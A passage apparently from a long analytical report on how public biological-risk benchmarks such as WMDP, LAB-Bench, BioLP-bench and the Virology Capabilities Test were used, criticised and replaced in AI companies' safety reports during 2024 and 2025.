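By raw score, unlearning removed about half of what Zephyr-7B knew about the subject, but after correcting for guessing, the loss is more than four-fifths. The correction formula is a simplification because it treats each answer as either known or a blind guess. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula will treat some of those guesses as known answers. Chance also affects the scores. At a score of 90 percent, the margin of error is a little under 2 points for biology and about 3 for the smaller chemistry set.

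Even a perfectly corrected score is not an estimate of risk. The test does not compare models with a search engine, so it cannot show uplift, and a model may score well on facts that anyone could have looked up. Li and colleagues did not compare models with human experts either. They used GPT-4 as the upper reference point, which made sense in early 2024 but soon became outdated.

The score also doesn't show how well a model would do at a task with many steps. If a task needs ten separate facts and a model has an 87 percent chance of knowing each one, it would know all ten only about a quarter of the time. Someone using the model might succeed far more often than that if they could check its answers, notice a failure and ask again, or might never succeed if they lacked the skill to carry out the steps.

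### The complaint that it is a science quiz

Ho and Berg thought that many of WMDP's questions were more like a science quiz than laboratory work. The sample question in the WMDP paper, in which the model picks one named mutation out of four, fits that description. Ho and Berg suggested this might be because the set was made for unlearning and not optimised to test practical laboratory knowledge. They put more trust in the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about experiments that have gone wrong.

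Li and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They warned that multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that appear only when a model carries out a whole task. They also noted that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that developers had probably used as training data, so a high score might reflect memorization rather than understanding.

In WMDP's defence, the paper suggests using it as a first screen, with a score above some threshold leading to fuller evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. It never offers the test as a way to settle whether a company should release a model. A quiz is good enough for screening because it only needs to catch the models worth a closer look, and false alarms take up only some experts' time. The proposal also bears on the claim that cheap tests crowded out costly ones, because a high score was meant to trigger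 expert testing, not replace it.

But the defence has limits. WMDP's developers invited people to rely on the score: they wrote in the paper that they hoped it would inform government frameworks for managing AI risk, and CAIS wanted it to help policymakers. They attached conditions to how the score should be read, but these are easy to overlook when a company uses WMDP in its own risk assessments, as xAI later did. WMDP also stops working as a screen once models saturate it, because every new model is then sent for expert review.

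### Borrowed tests of laboratory reasoning

Two other public tests from 2024 came closer to laboratory work, although neither was primarily a weapons test. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, released the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, or LAB-Bench, that July. It covers everyday biology research tasks, such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, handling DNA sequences and working out why a protocol failed. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor by much of the same team, describes the original's multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier.

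Two of its parts, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, later became common in risk assessments. For ProtocolQA, the writers introduced errors into laboratory protocols and asked what would fix the experiment. Ho and Berg doubted that invented errors resemble real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The questions in Cloning Scenarios are about the outcome of multi-step work with pieces of DNA. FutureHouse designed it to test whether a model could help professional biologists with new research.

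When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it relied on both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios to judge that the model could not meaningfully help novices make a weapon. Luca Righetti wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this kind of argument works only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. The final model scored 81 percent on ProtocolQA, where human experts with internet access had scored about 79, so it did not clearly fail. A near-final version did fall short on Cloning Scenarios, scoring 39.4 percent against the experts' 60. But experts typically need ten minutes to an hour for each of those questions, and some weapons involve no cloning, so a model could fail them and still be useful to a novice.

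Guessing gives a score of 20 percent on Cloning Scenarios, so after correction for guessing, the model scored about 24 percent and the experts 50. The test has only 41 questions, so the model's raw score has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction.

LAB-Bench's multiple-choice format may also have inflated the models' scores. When Laurent and colleagues replaced most of the multiple-choice questions with open ones and made the tasks more realistic, accuracy dropped by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model and the type of task. They changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from removing the answer options. The harder version still doesn't test physical lab work.

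BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in August 2024, requires models to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. *K-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark paper, classes it as a test of how well models understand laboratory protocols. The model reads a protocol into which Ivanov has inserted a mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes that it should ignore. It has to find and describe the mistake, and a second model grades the answer. Guessing helps little, and scores are much lower. By the figures Righetti cites, GPT-4o scored 17 percent and o1-preview 36 percent, with experts at an estimated 38. GPT-4o had scored 57 percent on ProtocolQA, which tests a similar skill. Someone who saw only the raw scores could conclude from ProtocolQA that GPT-4o was fairly competent at troubleshooting, and from BioLP-bench that it was very poor at it.

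BioLP-bench's protocols cover eleven routine biology techniques, and nothing in its design is specific to weapons. Meta nevertheless used it in assessing the risks of a model built for programming (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). The model scored 17.7 percent, and three other openly available models scored between 12.5 and 25.0 percent. Meta concluded that its model did no better than similar ones that people could already download. This is a reasonable argument that releasing another such model would add little danger, but it does not indicate how much any of the four would help a novice.

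## How public question sets spread through company reports, 2024 to mid-2025

Anthropic had built scores on multiple-choice questions about weapons into its safety rules before WMDP could have influenced it. The *Claude 3 Model Card* came out in March 2024, the same month as WMDP, and describes two private question sets, one on harmful biological knowledge and one on viral design. A score 25 percent higher than the previous model's on either set would have led to a review by experts, as would a written-task trial in which non-experts were more than 25 percent more accurate with the model than with Google alone. Claude 3 stayed below these thresholds. Anthropic also ran four public sets of medical questions, but only as background.

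### Which tests appeared where

WMDP first appeared in OpenAI's reports in the *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covers o1-preview. The card mentions WMDP once, in a list of "contextual evaluations not included here", and gives no score. OpenAI did report results on LAB-Bench questions, alongside much more labor-intensive work. It had 44 biologists make 5,575 comparisons between answers from models and human experts, and six experts used the model for a week to answer long questions about biological threats.

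The December version, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), repeats the sentence about WMDP word for word. The number of reported tests on biological and chemical threats rose from six to ten. OpenAI added BioLP-bench, 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and an exercise in which outside specialists tried 34 scenarios involving new weapons. It also rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. o1-preview had already matched human experts on the multiple-choice version, but on the rewritten one every model scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. The change suggests that a company could stop using multiple choice fairly easily when it wanted a harder test.

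Anthropic took up public biology question sets later. Its October 2024 *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentions automated knowledge tests, trials with non-experts and red-teaming, but names no question set. A month later, the US government's AI Safety Institute (US AISI, 2024) tested the same model on LAB-Bench. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card*, from February 2025, covers four parts of LAB-Bench and the then unpublished Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), as well as a written-task trial, expert red-teaming and 33 weapons questions that specialists graded by hand.

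In that report Anthropic called LAB-Bench saturated and said it could no longer use the test to rule out danger. Three months later Anthropic still ran LAB-Bench on Claude Opus 4, as one of ten biological evaluations. The lock-in claim predicts this kind of persistence, but this is a mild case, because Anthropic had nine other evaluations to go on and another LAB-Bench run took little effort.

Google DeepMind gave WMDP more prominence. Ho and Berg took WMDP biology and chemistry scores from the company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for chemical, biological and related risks, partly by red-teaming, but gave almost no detail. In April 2025, Amazon named WMDP, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench in its model card for Nova Premier and described red-teaming by several outside groups (Amazon, 2025).

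Amazon published the scores that July. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP chemistry | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% |

Nova Premier scored only about two points higher on WMDP biology than GPT-4 had in the original WMDP paper. An expert review gave more cause for concern. Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, gave the model 120 prompts, leaving out any question that appeared verbatim in WMDP, and three specialists scored each response. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, averaging 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross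 Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. Amazon judged the model safe to release. Krishna and colleagues list this review under uplift studies, but they describe no comparison group working without the model, so the review did not measure uplift in the usual sense.

In these reports, Google DeepMind and Amazon published WMDP scores, OpenAI mentioned the test without giving a score, and Anthropic did not list it among its evaluations. WMDP spread less widely than its reputation suggests, and much less widely than automatically graded questions in general.

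### What Epoch AI counted

The best survey of the period is Ho and Berg's June 2025 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They examined the latest model cards from eight companies. They defined a benchmark as a set of closed-ended questions that a computer grades, and found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Those percentages come from 19 evaluations in total.

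| Company and model | Benchmarks | Other evaluations | Benchmark share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 80% |

With so few tests, small decisions about how to classify them change the result. Ho and Berg counted the four parts of LAB-Bench as one test. Counting them separately would give Anthropic seven benchmarks out of thirteen, or 54 percent. One of OpenAI's other two tests had open-ended questions but automatic grading, and counting it as a benchmark would raise OpenAI's share to 75 percent. Ho and Berg acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that a broader one would strengthen their point.

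Google DeepMind's share was twice Anthropic's even though both companies ran four benchmarks, because Anthropic ran more tests of other kinds. Under the same definition, two of the ten tests in OpenAI's December 2024 report were benchmarks, or 20 percent. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, published in April 2025 and the first under its revised Preparedness Framework, also reported two benchmarks, but their share rose to 50 percent because OpenAI reported fewer other tests. This is consistent with benchmarks crowding out other tests, but it could also be because OpenAI had less time before each launch or had stopped publishing some of its results.

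The shares also give every test equal weight, so an automated quiz counts as much as Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people in that trial had up to two days to draft a plan. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. Ho and Berg likewise found that only Anthropic claimed one for its current models, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models.

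Ho and Berg could find nothing published by four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) on whether they had tested for biological risk. xAI came closest, writing in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four tests. WMDP had been free to download for over a year by then, so free access was not enough to make a company report a score.

Ho and Berg found that the most common public sets were the VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, and that models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP. They overstate this in their opening summary, where they write that all the commonly reported public benchmarks had saturated, since they exempt the VCT further down. Across a wider group of biology quizzes, models mostly trailed human experts in early 2023 and clearly outscored them on most of the quizzes by mid-2025. However, a benchmark can be saturated for some models and not others.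 Nova Premier's 48 percent on ProtocolQA was still informative about that model, even if the test no longer separated the leading ones.

### Why the sets kept spreading

Ho and Berg suggest that companies kept using saturated tests because reusing a test is easier than writing one, and because a familiar test allows comparison between models. Only the second reason produces increasing returns in Arthur's sense, since the ease of reusing a test doesn't depend on what other companies do.

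Another WMDP run is convenient because it costs little. Anthropic's trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet took up to 12 hours of each participant's time and then required Deloitte, the consultancy, to mark the plans, and a WMDP run avoids both. But a run costs the first company as little as the twentieth. Wider use spreads the builders' fixed cost more thinly, but that makes no difference to users, who never paid it.

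Comparison across companies and years is the clearest case of increasing returns. Anthropic gave it as a reason for using both LAB-Bench and the VCT. Krishna and colleagues relied on it when they described Nova Premier's WMDP scores as typical of leading models, which they said generally scored between 40 and 90 percent. Almost any capable model would fall within that range, so being typical offers little reassurance. Ho and Berg point out that, apart from the saturated public sets, readers rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's test. The tests that allowed comparison were therefore mostly those that no longer distinguished the best models.

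This effect was probably weaker than a count of adopters would suggest. OpenAI ran WMDP but did not publish the score, so other companies had nothing to compare with. OpenAI's rewritten ProtocolQA is also not comparable with the multiple-choice version that Amazon used. A closed test can also gain from shared use if companies agree to share it. Anthropic reported that the Frontier Model Forum circulated the VCT among the major companies before it was public so that they could track their models consistently.

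Ready-made code makes a test easier to adopt, and popular tests are more likely to attract someone willing to write and maintain that code. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, maintains Inspect Evals, a free library of tests. According to the library's *WMDP* page, a user can run the biology, chemistry or computer-security questions with a single command and get an accuracy score automatically. Maintainers were still updating the WMDP version in February 2026. The advantage goes mainly to the format, because anyone can add another automatically graded test to the same library, but a test that needs a panel of virologists can't be packaged this way.

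The code also makes scores slightly harder to compare. Unlike WMDP's original scoring, the Inspect version asks the model to write out its answer, so a model that refuses would presumably lose the mark. A cautious model could therefore appear to know less on the Inspect version than on the original.

Public question sets are also convenient because they are safe to publish. Krishna and colleagues praised WMDP for measuring danger without becoming a source of harmful information. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld some of its thresholds and results because it considered them sensitive. Such secrecy could make public sets look dominant, but it does not fully explain the pattern, because OpenAI published scores on sensitive questions while keeping the questions private.

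Unlearning researchers were a second group of WMDP users. Each paper that reports how far a method lowers the WMDP score gives the next paper a baseline to beat, so the test becomes more useful to that field as more papers use it. Any effect on company reports is indirect. Inspect Evals and Krishna and colleagues both mention WMDP's role in unlearning, but Amazon used it only to measure what its model knew. Unlearning research probably kept the test familiar and its code working, but there is no direct evidence that it led a company to adopt WMDP as a measure of risk.

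### The objections at the time

Igor Ivanov, who built BioLP-bench, doubted that the public sets measured what people thought they did. In a comment on the post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, he wrote that two models could score about the same on ProtocolQA while one got twice as many answers right on BioLP-bench, although the tests are supposed to measure similar skills. Another commenter pointed out that human experts and o1-preview had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, which might simply be harder. Amazon's later scores give this explanation some support, since Nova Premier beat Nova Pro by similar margins on the two tests, 14 points on one and 13 on the other. Two models from one company are weak evidence, though, and a difference in difficulty would not explain why two models score about the same on one test and very differently on the other.

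In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made a broader criticism of the theory behind the tests. They reviewed the public evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks and found four studies: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and Anthropic's trial of Claude 3. They argued that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, and knew of no study that linked it to later steps such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. They wanted researchers to study every step, concentrate on models built for biology, and describe the danger precisely before governments required tests.

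Their point about the missing link was sound, and it applied to written-task trials as much as to quizzes. They were less careful in concluding that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk, because the RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to exclude a modest effect. They also wrote that every study with an internet-only group had found a non-significant increase, but RAND had found a slight decrease, and their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

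Peppin and colleagues also noticed that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024, then graded trials and ran red-teaming for Anthropic and tested Amazon's models. Expert testing may therefore also have been path dependent, with companies returning to the few specialists who already knew how to do it.

OpenAI partly agreed with the criticism. It judged that o1 could not enable non-experts to make a biological threat because the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI treated the importance of the later steps as reassuring, even though none of its ten tests measured whether a novice could learn those skills. Ho and Berg replied to sceptics that many people already have access to laboratories and that existing tests cover a decent part of the process. They thought that demanding regular tests of the physical steps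 might be too strict a standard.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, preferred literature reviews and expert judgement to direct tests, but for a different technology, specialised programs such as those that design proteins. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, argues that these tools vary so much that a test for one may be meaningless for another. For example, a test of whether a protein-design tool can invent toxins does not apply to software that assembles genomes. Building a test can also create dangerous information, and the riskiest tools are hard to pick out for testing because many universities and companies build such tools and some of the best need relatively little computing power.

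Smith and colleagues therefore proposed starting with published research and interviews, which are cheap enough to cover many tools. If that left a worrying gap, red teams could probe the tool, and their findings could guide the design of automated tests. WMDP's builders had suggested nearly the opposite order, with a question set first and experts afterwards. For chatbots, however, Smith and colleagues called both automated tests and red-teaming important, so they were not arguing against the question sets in company reports. Their alternative would make comparison harder, because two expert panels can read the same literature and disagree.

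The demand for much harder tests was aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A 2024 post on Planned Obsolescence imagined a chief executive whose model passes a test of biology trivia, then one with questions that a web search cannot answer, then one on troubleshooting protocols. Each time, a sceptic can reasonably object that making a weapon is harder than passing the test, and the company moves on to a slightly harder one. The post warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly safeguards. Ho and Berg's review partly bore this out. By mid-2025 models had outscored experts on most of the public quizzes, but Ho and Berg still called the implications for real danger highly ambiguous.

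As a remedy, the post proposed deciding first what evidence would convince people, then working backwards. Its "gold standard" was a large randomized trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, a basic secure laboratory and perhaps three months, and would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the techniques alone. For a hundred participants, the allowances alone would total $5 million. The post acknowledged that the trial might be impractical or unethical, and suggested having a trusted team carry out the most dangerous steps.

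Ho and Berg thought that companies might manage laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every model, but doubted that even these would be conclusive. A trial could exaggerate the danger if it supplied equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if participants had less time and determination than an attacker. Someone would also have to decide what success rate is too high. The Planned Obsolescence post asked whether drastic action would be warranted if 5 percent of the non-experts succeeded, or only if 50 percent did, and gave no answer.

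## The Virology Capabilities Test and the first stronger safeguards, 2025

By early 2025 leading models outscored experts on many public biology quizzes, but nobody knew how much practical laboratory advice they could give. To measure this, SecureBio and CAIS, with researchers at MIT and the Brazilian university UFABC, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April. By mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI had each applied their stricter rules for biological risk to a model for the first time. Both companies based these decisions mostly on evidence other than the VCT.

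### Questions from the bench

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test. Many of the questions came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments. A typical question describes how someone has been growing a virus and what has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely cause. Many questions include a picture, and in the 279-question version that Reflection used in 2026, 172 can't be answered without one.

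The VCT's questions were meant to be ones that a web search could not answer. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that models were already known to be good at academic information. He wanted to test practical help, including unwritten knowledge that experienced colleagues pass on. Such questions cover tacit knowledge that an expert can put into words when asked, but they cannot test manual skill. Ho and Berg trusted the VCT more than WMDP or LAB-Bench because of its practical focus.

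The scoring is also stricter. Each of the 322 questions comes with a list of statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong one. If a question has five statements, there are 32 possible answers and only one is right, so a blind guess succeeds about 3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent on a four-option question.

A model with partial knowledge also scores lower. If it judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a five-statement question right with probability p⁵.

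| Statements judged correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 95% | 77% |

The two middle rows are close to the real scores. Human experts averaged 22.1 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. On these simplified assumptions, the score nearly doubled because reliability on single statements rose from about 74 to about 85 percent. All-or-nothing marking makes sense for laboratory advice, since one wrong step can ruin an experiment, but it makes gaps in reliability look larger. Ho and Berg also noticed that models did better on the VCT in ordinary multiple choice, and even when they had to write out an answer, so a VCT score means little unless the reader knows which format was used.

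### Beating 94 percent of experts

The experts could use the internet, and they answered only questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review. The most quoted result is that o3 outperformed 94 percent of them when each was compared with it on questions from their own field. The model still got more than half of the test wrong.

AI Frontiers instead puts o3 at the 95th percentile, a trivial difference because one person out of 57 would shift the figure by almost two points. It also reports that GPT-4o, an older model, outscored 53 percent of the experts, so a typical virologist was already scoring below an AI model on this test before o3 came out. Ho and Berg suggest that the human scores may be low because some questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

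The commentary claims too much when it concludes that "we have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk". It argues that a few hundred people from top virology programmes used to have these skills and hundreds of millions of chatbot users now have access to them. That treats a novice with a chatbot as equivalent to a trained virologist, which the VCT did not test because no novices took part, with or without a model.

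### Had the test already worn out?

Anthropic called the VCT saturated in May 2025, a month after the test was published. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sets the threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1 percent, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed months earlier. Ho and Berg thought it was probably a mistake to call the test saturated. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8 percent, which could be near the achievable maximum only if about half of the questions were faulty. They found this implausible given the review the questions had gone through.

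Ho and Berg are right if saturation means that a test no longer distinguishes between models. The VCT still separated o3 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6 percent, and both from their predecessors. Anthropic, however, wanted a test that a safe model would fail, and once all of its current models passed, it could no longer use the VCT to clear any of them. It would have been more accurate to say that the models had crossed a threshold. "Saturated" suggests that further gains carry no information, but a rise from 25 to 60 percent on practical virology would be a good reason to worry.

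A study that asked forecasters what a high VCT score would mean used a higher threshold than the expert average, the performance of the best of five teams of virologists.

### What forecasters made of it

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team on the VCT. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison with SecureBio. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that o3 had already matched the best team in April 2025.

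This does not mean the risk had become 1.5 percent. The experts were asked to imagine models achieving the result by early 2026, and models that did so this soon would probably have gained other dangerous abilities as well. The fivefold rise therefore reflects everything the score would indicate, and skill at virology questions may account for little of it.

Experts in the same study also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent, slightly lower than for the VCT score, although making a virus ought to be far more alarming than a test result. The difference may be noise in a panel of 46, but the similarity of the figures suggests that the experts either considered the VCT an extremely good proxy or did not distinguish sharply between frightening scenarios.

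A later panel also did not respond as the study had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters at least four months after the o3 result became public, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is loose because the panels were different, but there is no sign that the o3 result had moved opinion anywhere near fivefold.

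The 2025 study's findings on safeguards were more encouraging. In the influenza scenario, the experts' median forecast fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against jailbreaks (techniques for getting round refusals) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts were right, safeguards would be worth adopting before anyone had established how dangerous the models were.

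### Claude Opus 4 and the rule about doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. It is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy requires these protections if a model reaches that threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's earlier models had all stayed at ASL-2.

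Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it had not found that the model had done so. It called the decision precautionary and provisional. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), work on the safeguards had begun when the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them. By the time the results for Opus 4 came in, the company had already done much of the work that a cautious decision would require.

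Anthropic ran seven tests for this threshold and three more for the higher one, which concerns state weapons programmes. It was confident that Opus 4 had not reached the higher threshold.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's bar |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | 2.53 times the control score | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk |
| Three days of red-teaming by Deloitte | Substantially more risk in some steps, with critical errors remaining | No fixed bar |
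| Two long virology tasks, using software tools | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules danger out, above 0.8 rules it in |
| VCT | Above the expert average | 22.1% |
| Weapons knowledge questions, graded by hand | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| DNA design task involving suppliers' screening | No complete success | Complete success for one pathogen |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level or better on three | All four |

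Three of the seven were question sets, counting the private one that specialists graded. They contributed little to the decision, as a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 shows. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time and left it at ASL-2, although both models beat the expert average on the VCT. Both also scored 17 on the weapons questions, one fewer than two older Claude models had scored. Opus 4 led on three parts of LAB-Bench, but Sonnet 4 was also close to human level there.

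The more laborious tests distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 much better. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.64 on the long virology tasks, Deloitte's specialists rated it clearly below Opus 4, and it raised scores by a factor of 1.70 in the planning trial. Quizzes don't measure how well a model advises novices, but Perrigo also reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 had done this better than earlier models.

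The bar for the weapons questions supports a complaint in the AI Frontiers commentary that companies set some thresholds so high that actual virologists would fall short. An average expert would be expected to beat the experts' performance on about half of the 33 questions. Anthropic described beating it on 17 as "well below the threshold of concern", though it also thought that grading by hand made the score unreliable.

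Chemical weapons played little part in the decision. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes.

### A planning trial with an unclear scale

The planning trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, with its research tools but without its safeguards. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

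The control group averaged 25 percent (±13 points), compared with 42 percent (±11) for participants using Sonnet 4 and 63 percent (±13) for those using Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic cautioned that written trials are much weaker proxies than real attempts, which also involve materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, but it kept a similar threshold as a precaution.

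An uplift of 2.53 was acceptable under the company's own rule, but the margin was thin. With the control group at 25 percent, the limit of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent, only 7 points above the Opus 4 group's score and well within the stated uncertainty. The same plans would have reached the limit exactly if the control group had scored 22.5 percent. The ratio is unreliable because its denominator, the control group's score, is small and comes from so few people.

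Ho and Berg found the upper threshold harder to understand. Five times 25 percent is 125 percent, so unless scores could exceed 100, no group could ever have reached it. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, the rubric or the reasoning behind the thresholds. It also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg guessed that this was the gain divided by the score with the model:

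raw uplift = (score with model − control score) / score with model

On that reading the two thresholds are the same, because a fivefold score gives a raw uplift of (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. Opus 4's raw uplift was (63 − 25) / 63, or about 0.6. If raw uplift meant the difference between the scores, a group would have needed to score 105 percent to reach the threshold. A fivefold gain would have been possible on a 100-point scale only if the control group had scored 20 or less.

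Some secrecy about such a trial is reasonable, but as Ho and Berg pointed out, knowing the range of a score would hardly help an attacker. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. That seems right, because the policy puts the burden on Anthropic to show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. A trial this small could not show that for Opus 4, though it also could not show that the model was dangerous.

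### ChatGPT agent in July

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI justified the classification by arguing that its earlier models were already "on the cusp", that the new one was somewhat better, and that small steps that each look harmless can together cross the threshold.

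Four of OpenAI's seven lines of evidence were fixed sets of questions:

- On long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the agent scored above 20 percent at every stage, and so did o3 with web access.
- On SecureBio's 350 virology questions it did no better than earlier models, and even GPT-4o had beaten the human average of 40 percent.
- On the rewritten ProtocolQA it did best of all the models tested but stayed below the median expert.
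- On private multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, every model tested outscored a strong expert (the 80th percentile, at 63 percent) and none reached the experts' consensus score of 80.

The 40 percent on the virology questions is not comparable with the VCT's 22.1 percent because they come from different SecureBio question sets. A reader who confused the two sets would badly misjudge how a model compared with people.

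Signature Science, a contractor with national security experience, tested whether the model could help design new threats and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could help graduate students a good deal, but a novice would still need laboratory skills and judgement. Some of the model's errors could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

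SecureBio made the remaining assessment, partly using the VCT. It picked 15 questions that o3 usually failed and 10 that o3 always got right. Like o3, the agent failed the hard questions and got the easy ones right. The agent did better than o3 on ten questions from another SecureBio set, World-Class Biology, answering four correctly where o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen those ten because they depended on searching the literature, the agent's strength, so the result indicates improvement in that area but doesn't measure overall improvement. Two virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found that it was better at locating obscure publications and could handle several parts of a project in one request, which gave a clearer path to harm.

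Question sets alone could not have justified classifying ChatGPT agent as High, because o3 scored about the same on most of them and OpenAI had not classed it as High. Most of the evidence of change came from the specialists. Earlier question-set results may well have helped OpenAI place the older models "on the cusp", but it did not say how much weight it gave them. OpenAI soon treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

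The VCT may have had more influence at xAI than at companies that did more testing, because xAI had published no biological test results of its own to set against an outside score. The test's makers had sent their results to the main AI companies months before publication. According to Chow, xAI responded with a draft framework that acknowledged the work and said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards on virology questions, which was a modest result. OpenAI told Chow that it had added protections to o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic had published its VCT scores without proposing specific measures in response.

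### A harder test in the same format

The arrival of the VCT can be read as ordinary improvement, in which a better test replaced worn-out ones. Critics had complained that older question sets tested facts anyone could look up, used invented errors and rewarded guessing. The VCT's makers addressed each complaint and measured human experts in the same format. Companies adopted it before it was public, so they were not locked in to the older tests.

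The VCT's format supports the case for lock-in. When the old questions became too easy, 57 virologists wrote more questions, and the result was again a percentage compared with an expert average. The test's success led SecureBio to build its Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests by the same method. SecureBio itself describes the VCT as "the leading reference point for AI-bio risk discussions", a status that gives the test the kind of increasing returns that Arthur described.

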